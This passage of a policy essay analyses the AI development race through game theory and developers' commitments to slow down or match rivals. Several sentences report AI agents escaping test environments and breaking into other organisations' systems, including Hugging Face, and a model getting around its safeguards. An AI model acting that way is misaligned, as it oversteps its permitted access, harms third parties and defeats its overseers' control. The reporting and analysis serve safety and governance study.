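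The two sides are closer than they first appear. A critic whom Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had answered granted in War on the Rocks that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but rejects the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. Later studies also mostly find that a state's conduct in one dispute affects later disputes linked to it, for example because they involve the same adversary.

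### Companies that change

That last finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply these models to AI developers, because the same few companies keep competing over similar decisions. A rival should therefore be able to learn something about a developer's next move from how that developer has treated it before, and probably less from how the developer has treated a regulator or a newspaper.

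But a company's reputation may belong partly to its leaders, who can leave. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus write in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that scholars increasingly agree that reputations attach to leaders as well as to states. When a new chief executive takes over, rivals may have to learn again what to expect. They could draw on the new leader's conduct elsewhere, since Goldfien and colleagues argue that a leader's domestic choices can inform foreign expectations as much as past foreign policy does. Rivals might learn similarly from how a chief executive treats employees who object to a launch.

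A leader who expects to leave soon also has less reason to protect a reputation. In Kreps and Wilson's model, with the payoffs in the first table, an ordinary chain gives in to the first newcomer if it values profits in the next town less than a third as much as profits now. A chief executive who cares only about results during his tenure, and will probably be gone before the next confrontation, is in much the same position.

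The end of a race has a similar effect. If developers believe that one more generation of models may settle the contest, they are in the same position as a chain store in its last few towns, where an ordinary chain begins to give in. A reputation built on years of routine releases may then be a poor guide to how a developer will make the decision that matters most.

New owners and new debts can change a developer's behaviour without changing its record. A rival might reasonably doubt that a company with rent commitments as large as Anthropic's would stop, even if the company had always been cautious. But a developer running out of money might stop much sooner than rivals would expect from its record.

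### What a name for never stopping gains and loses

In the chain-store game, a reputation for fighting deters entry because a competitor that expects a fight does better by staying out (a payoff of 0 rather than −0.5). In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, a firm that expects its rival never to stop does better by racing (1.18 rather than 0.74). A reputation for never stopping therefore encourages a close rival to keep racing, though it may still discourage a developer that is far behind and has little chance of catching up.

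A reputation for toughness can help against a close rival in one situation, when both firms are willing to stop but each hopes to stop second. If a firm is known never to stop first, its rival has no reason to wait and may stop first, but only if it believes the tough firm will follow. The firm therefore benefits from a reputation for never stopping first but always stopping once its rival has. If the rival concludes instead that the firm will never stop, both race, and each gets 1.18 when it could have had nearly 10.

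Rivals can't easily tell these two reputations apart, because a developer that would follow a rival in stopping and one that would never stop have the same record until somebody stops. Every fast release adds to a reputation for toughness, but a developer can't show that it would follow until a rival goes first. It can start with smaller steps, such as matching a rival's short delay. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators could become part of such a record once the evaluators are working inside OpenAI.

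## What developers have promised about rivals, and what they did

Some developers have promised in writing to wait for a rival or even help it. Others have reserved the right, also in writing, to lower their own standards if a rival's are lower. Their conduct in 2026 gives some idea of how reliable these promises are.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, and a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

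The promise covers a situation where restraint would do a lot of good. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose three teams with full enmity have capabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The leader's safety level is 0.1, so the risk of disaster is 90%. If the second-place team drops out, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%.

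But OpenAI can easily avoid keeping the promise. It decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is careful enough, and how close the rival is to AGI. If it wanted to keep competing, it could conclude that the rival was careless or that AGI was three years away, and nobody outside could prove it wrong. OpenAI also wrote in the same Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence AGI's impact.

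OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the clause among the parts of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome, along with a cap on shareholders' returns. By April 2026 the company's position had changed. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, because its new principles left the promise out. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Sharing it widely is hard to reconcile with helping one project finish first.

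However, OpenAI didn't formally withdraw the promise. The Charter still contained the clause in late June, two months after the new principles appeared. A rival that wanted to rely on the clause would have to guess which of the two documents OpenAI meant to follow.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up.

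On its face, this promise didn't depend on rivals, and such a promise isn't credible in either of the games in the first section. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the current policy from inside Anthropic, points out that the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was at fault for giving that impression.

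At least one outsider says Anthropic employees told him, on more than a dozen occasions, that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy was binding. He wrote this in a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong. When he asked about a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, which he thought Anthropic had broken, they pointed him to the policy as the explicit commitment. If he remembers correctly, Anthropic gained some of the trust that a binding promise earns while keeping the right to change the policy.

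Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still gives the reasons. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

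This is a matching claim about safety standards, and it concerns a situation that Anthropic acknowledges "has not yet arisen" but considers likely enough to prepare for. Since Anthropic could change the policy at any time, it could have kept the pledge until a rival forced the choice. The best argument for changing it early is that a company looks worse if it drops a rule just when the rule would first put it at a disadvantage. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for breaking its commitments officially now rather than silently later, though he also thinks the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments".

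Before Anthropic replaced the old policy, it had missed some of its requirements and loosened others, though only slightly. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other evaluations. It judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers the standard addressed didn't call for protection against them. Each change may have been sensible, but each time Anthropic decided what the rule meant and what should follow from missing it. It has published nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them since February 2026.

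### When Anthropic would wait now

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

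Anthropic will also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. The delay will last until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The two promises to delay apply only to models that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to about five times the cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were only keeping progress from slowing.

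Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. This situation could be common, since a leading model has typically stayed on top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. The promise to match careful competitors is also fragile because it depends on all of them being careful. Suppose there are four, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one. Its chance of getting such evidence about all four is only 41%.

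Anthropic has to wait only when the evidence is clear or strong, so it need not wait when it knows little about its rivals, which it admits will often be the case. Rivals that want Anthropic to wait therefore have a good reason to show it their safety work. But if two developers both adopted such a policy and neither showed the other anything, both could race without breaking their commitments.

Still, in theory the new commitments are more believable than the old pledge, because a developer that would rather not race has reason to keep them. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. A rival can't rely on that, since Anthropic hasn't said what would make it pause.

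### Permission to lower a standard

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written the opposite kind of clause. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

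This is close to a matching claim written in advance, but the last condition, that the developer stay more protective than its rival, limits the damage. Two developers that both kept to it couldn't lower each other's standards step by step. A third developer with no such rule could still lead both of them to lower their standards to just above its own.

Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

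| Promise or permission | What triggers it | Who judges the trigger | Can outsiders see it? | What does breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: stop competing and assist | A careful rival will probably build AGI within about two years | OpenAI | No, it depends on a private forecast and a view of the rival's values | No set penalty, perhaps some trust and staff |
| Anthropic until February 2026: pause | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Anthropic | Partly, through its published evaluations | No set penalty, and the company could change the rule |
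| Anthropic now: delay while ahead | It has a highly capable model and clearly no close competitor | Anthropic | Poorly, because rivals' unreleased models are hidden | No set penalty, but outside reviewers may object publicly |
| Anthropic now: match careful competitors | Strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk | Anthropic | Partly, if competitors publish their safety work | The same |
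| OpenAI (April 2025): may lower its requirements | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | The release yes, the safeguards only partly | No set penalty for ignoring its own conditions |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025): may not adopt its protocols | Others don't adopt similar ones | Google DeepMind | Partly, through other companies' policies | Nothing, because it is a permission |

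In every row, the company that would have to act on the promise also decides whether the trigger has occurred. Anthropic has the most outside checks on its judgement. External reviewers can publish their disagreements with its risk reports, an outside firm reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, and employees can report violations anonymously. Its board must approve policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. But the board can still remove a promise that has become burdensome.

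Breaking a promise to a government can have more serious consequences. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* documents how the company meets its obligations under laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. That amount is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but the fine gives a state a reason to investigate. Anthropic likewise covers its legal duties in separate documents, so its commitments about competitors remain voluntary.

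OpenAI also made safety commitments to state attorneys general when it restructured. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that those commitments cover the decisions OpenAI's employees made around a cyberattack in July 2026, in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit like this makes carelessness riskier for a developer, but a rival couldn't use it to enforce a promise to slow down.

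### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises concerns promises they made to governments. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using detailed criteria and counting only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

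A zero means that outsiders can't confirm that a company kept its word. It doesn't prove that the company broke it, because a company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it. But for a rival deciding whether to slow down, an unconfirmed promise may be nearly as bad as a broken one.

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic later welcomed commitments from more than 16 companies to follow safety and security plans, but asked governments to enforce transparency about those plans. In 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress before the next summit, in Paris, and cited its Preparedness Framework as evidence.

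It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but nobody can check whether it would give up a profitable model until it has to choose. The Seoul promise to hold back a model had no exception for careless rivals, whereas OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 policy both make some safeguards depend on what rivals do. These changes weakened the most demanding part of the Seoul promise before anyone had clearly tested it.

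### Statements that cost little

Several people with influence over their companies' plans signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employee statement of July 2026, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing down, but they didn't ask any company to use them. Someone eager to race could also sign, because the tools might take years to develop and would bind rivals too.

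The statement may still have helped reluctant racers. John Schulman wrote that he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need ways to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it. In an assurance game, if a developer learns that its rival's chief scientist wants the option to slow down, it has some reason to think the rival is more likely to do so. But Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in his own comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

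Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Los Angeles Times describes four levels of agreement between governments that he proposed, from easiest to hardest:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. tests of all models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
3. a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause.

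He argued that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". Anthropic couldn't bring about any of these alone, and in the essay it committed only to letting in outside evaluators.

Altman called that a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that AI companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That last statement undercuts any later claim by OpenAI that it had to match an American rival's lower standards. But he also said progress would stay rapid, and he didn't specify a pace or any work that OpenAI would stop.

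On 29 September both companies and other leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which does not commit them to slowing down. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the accord is voluntary. A company that broke it would therefore suffer only embarrassment and perhaps the loss of the government's goodwill.

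### Pauses after incidents and a delay by choice

Developers did pause or shelve valuable work in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In September it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after another model got around its safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, after its models broke out of sealed tests and into other organisations' systems.

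These pauses were expensive, because computing power a company has already paid for earns nothing while idle. They show that developers will sometimes accept a delay for safety even when rivals are close behind, which counts against the strongest form of the claim that competition prevents a developer from stopping.

These actions are weaker evidence of restraint towards rivals. A developer that wanted only to win would also stop a model that was breaking into other companies' systems, because it could otherwise face lawsuits and lose customers. OpenAI also tied its return to training in September to its own safeguards, so its rivals could not lengthen or shorten the pause.

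OpenAI also said it would hold off on going public this year while it continued its safety work. Waiting could be a sacrifice, because going public raises money for chips. But the months after a series of security failures are a bad time to sell shares, so OpenAI may have given up little by waiting.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next flagship model is better evidence, because the company chose it to meet a higher safety standard. The frontier has recently advanced about 1.6 points every six weeks on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic should lose less ground than that because its other research continues, but new models bring in most of its revenue.

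Even so, Anthropic didn't offer the delay in exchange for anything, so a rival gets the same six weeks whether or not it slows down too. Even if Anthropic didn't intend the delay as a test, it could still show whether a rival will follow, as a leader's slowdown does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. By early December, rivals had had only a few days to respond.

### What happened to the evaluator pledges

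The pledges to let in outside evaluators are the best test so far of how one developer matches another's precaution. Both companies made their pledges on 12 September and had signed agreements by mid-November.

Amodei had promised evaluators access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked that evaluators control what they publish and do no other significant business with the company. OpenAI then published its own principles, which give a company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). A short delay can be reasonable, since describing an unfixed weakness could help an attacker.

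Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay for the work, so the choice didn't meet the letter's conditions. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that will publish its own results. This description of the access comes from Anthropic, but METR could damage the reputation it has built on testing models if it endorsed a sham.

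In private, both companies had asked for more control than their chief executives had suggested. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

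Part of the dispute arises because the companies fear that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. This is a real difficulty, since the details that show how dangerous a model is are sometimes the ones a competitor would want.

In October OpenAI also fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but evaluators will learn less from employees who believe the two men.

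In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), and later test its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run, but has a narrower scope than it had proposed |
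| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by analysing the inside of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Under these terms, assessors see less than an employee can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak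 to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. It also reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a longer visit, but still only six weeks.

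The agreements contain some protection against a whitewash. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that Apollo can publicly describe the limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, however, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers of the final reports should therefore be able to tell roughly how much OpenAI withheld.

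Mowshowitz concludes that the programme is welcome but doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. If so, the accord made it easier for OpenAI to do less, because the company could say it had kept the weaker of its two promises.

A rival that relied on Altman's words in September would have concluded that OpenAI matches a precaution within hours. By November, it could see that OpenAI had taken two months to match part of one. The partial match is still more than talk, since the four assessors may publish findings that hurt the company. But none of them is responsible for checking how fast OpenAI is advancing, so Anthropic would learn little from even a favourable report about whether OpenAI had slowed down.

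OpenAI has since released some evidence of how fast it is moving, though it had not promised to. It published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, which Mowshowitz calls "an excellent sign."

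## Agreements to slow down if others do

Anthropic's six-week delay was unconditional. Under a conditional agreement, each developer would slow down in exchange for the others doing the same.

### What a conditional promise has to settle

A developer that says "we will slow down if others do" hasn't said who the others are, what counts as slowing down or how long it would last. It can use each gap as an excuse later, and its rivals know this. A promise that a rival can act on has to settle five things:

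| Part | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The industry | Four named companies |
| Trigger | Others slow down | At least three of the four sign by 1 March |
| Act required | Develop more carefully | Start no training run above an agreed size |
| Duration | Until it is safe | Six months, renewable |
| Exit | If circumstances change | 30 days' notice, or at once if an outside body confirms a breach |

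The last two parts, the rules for leaving and the length of the term, are the hardest to get right. If a company can leave overnight, others have little reason to rely on its promise, but if it can't leave at all, it stays bound even when an outsider overtakes it. A short fixed term limits what a company can lose by trusting the wrong rival. But as the end approaches, a cheater has less future cooperation to lose, like the chain store in its last few towns. An expectation of renewal can reduce this problem.

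### Deadlock and the threshold agreement

Suppose company A promises to slow down once company B has slowed down, and B makes the same promise about A. Even if both are sincere, they can race forever without breaking their promises, because each is waiting for the other to slow down first.

A threshold agreement removes the deadlock because no company has to slow down first. Each company signs a text that has no force until enough others have signed, and then all signatories start slowing down on the same day. Governments have used such thresholds in treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals.

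In an example with invented figures, there are four developers. Each one that slows down loses 5 in business but reduces the shared danger, and that reduction is worth 2 to each of the four.

| Developers that slow down | Payoff to each that slows | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | – |

Each developer gains 3 by racing, whatever the others do, so this is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. Without an agreement, all four race and get 0.

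If the agreement takes effect only when all four have signed, A risks nothing by signing. Its signature makes no difference unless the other three sign too, and then it raises A's payoff from 0 to 3. But any one developer can block the agreement. If each has an independent 90% chance of being willing to sign, the chance that all four are willing is only 66%.

The chance that at least three are willing is 95%, so a threshold of three looks safer. If B and C have signed, A gains by signing, because its payoff rises from 0 to 1. But once those three are bound, D gets 6 by staying out and only 3 by joining. Each developer would prefer to be the one that stays out, so each may put off signing in the hope that the other three will sign. A threshold of two fails because if only two signed, each would get −1.

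The agreement can give D a reason to join by requiring less of the three signatories until D joins. Suppose they slow down by only a third of the full amount while D stays out, and costs and benefits shrink in proportion. D then gets 2 by staying out and 3 by joining, so it joins.

A threshold determines when an agreement takes effect, but it doesn't stop developers from breaking it. Once all four have signed, each could still gain 3 by secretly racing, so they also need a penalty larger than 3, such as a deposit that a cheater forfeits. The threshold alone would be enough for reluctant racers with the payoffs of an assurance game. Real developers differ in size, so the threshold might depend on the signatories' computing power as well as their number, much as the Montreal Protocol's depended on consumption.

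### Commitments that a developer can refuse

In the example, D lost nothing by refusing to sign. Han, Pereira and colleagues later used the model from their 2019 paper, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, to study what happens when signatories treat refusers differently.

Pairs of developers race over *W* rounds for a prize *B*. A safe developer pays a cost *c* each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed *s* > 1, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out its gains. Each round, the two also share a benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. Developers in a population of 100 tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

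When the prize is close, it outweighs everything else, and two thresholds follow:

- **Safety is better for the group if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.** Two unsafe developers reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep it with probability 1 − *p*. They do worse if *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1.
- **Safety spreads by itself if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).** Against an even mix of opponents, a safe developer only ever wins half a prize, and only from other safe ones. An unsafe one wins a whole prize from safe opponents and half from unsafe ones, three times as much before allowing for speed and disaster.

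At a speed of 1.5, when the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if all were safe, but they drift towards being unsafe. In a simulation with a risk of 75%, 81% of the population ended up unsafe.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, give formulas for the payoffs per round. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000, they are:

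| Risk | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| 75% | 51 | 0.6 | 38.1 | 19.3 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the other two are assurance games. At 75%, a developer that was sure its opponent would be safe would choose to be safe too. But a developer that thinks its opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects a payoff of 28.7 from being unsafe and 25.8 from being safe.

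The 2019 model also includes developers that play tit-for-tat, meaning they start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. They slow down if others do, without any agreement. Tit-for-tat doesn't help when the prize is close, because an unsafe opponent gets ahead in the first round and stays ahead. When the race lasts a million rounds, the prize hardly matters, and at the same 75% risk only 13% to 20% of the population is unsafe. Tit-for-tat is therefore weakest when developers expect the race to end soon. Han and colleagues also find that adding more teams to a short race makes unsafe development more common.

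In the 2021 version, two developers can sign a commitment to be safe before they race, and it takes effect only if both sign. They follow one of five strategies:

1. Sign, be safe and punish a partner that cheats.
2. Sign and be safe, but leave punishment to others.
3. Sign and cheat.
4. Refuse to sign and be unsafe.
5. Refuse to sign but be safe anyway.

Developers that follow either of the first two race unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign. Only signatories who cheat can be punished. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and slows the punisher by 0.3 or 1.

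When the risk is below the 33% threshold, developers that openly refuse to sign prevail. In the lower part of the middle range, where the commitment matters most, signatories that punish cheats do best. At higher risks, developers that are safe without signing prevail. At a risk of 60%, two signatories get 51 each, less the cost of making the commitment. A refuser gets only 30.8 against a signatory, because the signatory races too, so the refuser can't exploit others' caution as D did.

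Han and colleagues compare voluntary commitments with punishing all unsafe developers, whether or not they have signed anything. Commitments do better in two situations. When the risk is low and punishment is effective and barely sets back the punisher, unconditional punishment suppresses fast development that would have benefited the group. Under a commitment system, developers who openly refuse to sign go unpunished. When the risk is in the middle range and punishment sets the punisher back a lot, unconditional punishment leaves many developers unsafe, and commitments reduce their number. In much of the high-risk range, both systems produce safe behaviour.

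If punishing a cheat slows the punisher by 1, a safe developer comes to a standstill while the cheat continues at a speed of 0.5, so some cheats survive. An outside institution that punishes signatories who cheat gets similar results without slowing any competitor. If its penalty is only 0.5, it deters less risk-taking, both useful and harmful.

The case for leaving refusers alone depends on who suffers from a disaster. In this model, only the unsafe developer loses. If a disaster hurt everyone, some of the risk-taking counted as beneficial in the model would be harmful. Stafford and Trager also object that an earlier version of the model leaves out strategic choice and treats safety as something natural selection can produce by weeding out unsafe developers. The payoffs explain why signing can be attractive, but the percentages aren't forecasts of how four or five companies whose executives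 plan ahead would behave.

### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

A leader could also offer a laggard something in return for staying out of the race. In Stafford and Trager's model, two states decide in each period whether to do research, which can produce a discovery but can also cause an accident that harms both. One future discovery, though nobody knows which, will be a transformative AI that permanently benefits the winner and harms the loser.

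Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, they return to racing permanently. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents. The leader is sure to come first and no longer has to fear accidents in the laggard's laboratories.

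Sharing knowledge with the laggard keeps it close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honor the agreement. Paying the laggard money instead would fail. If the leader paid in installments, it would pull ahead until the laggard was no longer a threat, then stop paying. If it paid a lump sum, the laggard could keep the money and race anyway.

This is why the size of the gap matters. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. Winning brings a payoff of 1 per period from then on, and losing brings a payoff of −4.

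| Laggard is behind by | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would stay out | Would share | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would stay out | Prefers to stop sharing | Race |

A laggard that is one step behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. When the laggard is three steps behind, the leader sees no need to share because it will probably win anyway. If ordinary AI knowledge is worth less than in this example, a distant laggard may drop out without a pact, and if it is worth much more, no pact is possible at any gap. Higher stakes in the final discovery can make a pact easier, because they make the leader more willing to share at a gap where the laggard would already accept.

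The pact is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that forgo nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, though protection by nuclear-armed allies also helps explain this.

This bargain would be harder for AI companies. The leader has to offer something that others can't get without it, but DeepSeek matched o1 within months without OpenAI's help. The bargain also requires the dangerous technology to be separate from the useful ones, but a company that gave up training more capable general-purpose models would be giving up its main product.

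### Pausing from behind

Some people on AI safety forums have argued that a laggard should pause first, without being paid to. If it is going to lose anyway, it is better off losing to a leader that has time to be careful. Once the laggard has stopped, the leader can slow down without the laggard overtaking it.

Suppose the laggard values its own victory at 1, the leader's at 0.3 and a disaster at 0. Whoever wins, the risk of disaster is 40% if the leader hurries and 20% if it takes its time. If the laggard has a 2% chance of winning, racing has an expected value of 0.188. Pausing gives up that chance, and is worth 0.24 if the leader slows down in response and 0.18 if it doesn't. The laggard should therefore pause if it sees at least a 14% chance that the leader will slow down. If its chance of winning is 10%, that threshold rises to 70%. At 15%, it should race even if the leader is certain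 to slow down in response to a pause.

The argument therefore depends on several conditions. The laggard must be almost sure to lose, get little from second place, and prefer the leader's victory to a disaster. The leader must be able to confirm that the laggard has paused, and still win if the laggard resumes. A pause short enough for the leader to still win must also make its AI noticeably safer.

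Each condition is open to doubt. If progress comes in sudden jumps, the laggard can't be sure it has lost, nor the leader that it can wait without being overtaken. A pause of a few months may do little for safety if the technical problems are hard. With several laggards, all of them would have to pause, or the leader could still be overtaken. And a leader that raced further ahead to secure its lead would create the danger the pause was meant to reduce.

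Companies rarely meet the conditions now, because several are close to the frontier and second place is still worth a good deal. The argument applies better to a late stage of a race, when one developer is clearly ahead and the others fear an accident more than they mind the leader winning.

### Decision procedures that a rival can read

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, neither player can reward or punish the other later. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that they can still cooperate if each hands its decision to a computer program and the programs can read each other. Each player submits this program:

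*If the other program is identical to this one, slow down. Otherwise, race.*

With the payoffs from the first section, two players that both submit this program get 3 each. If B submits anything else, A's program races and B gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by changing its program. The programs also don't deadlock, because each responds to the other's text and doesn't have to wait for the other's move.

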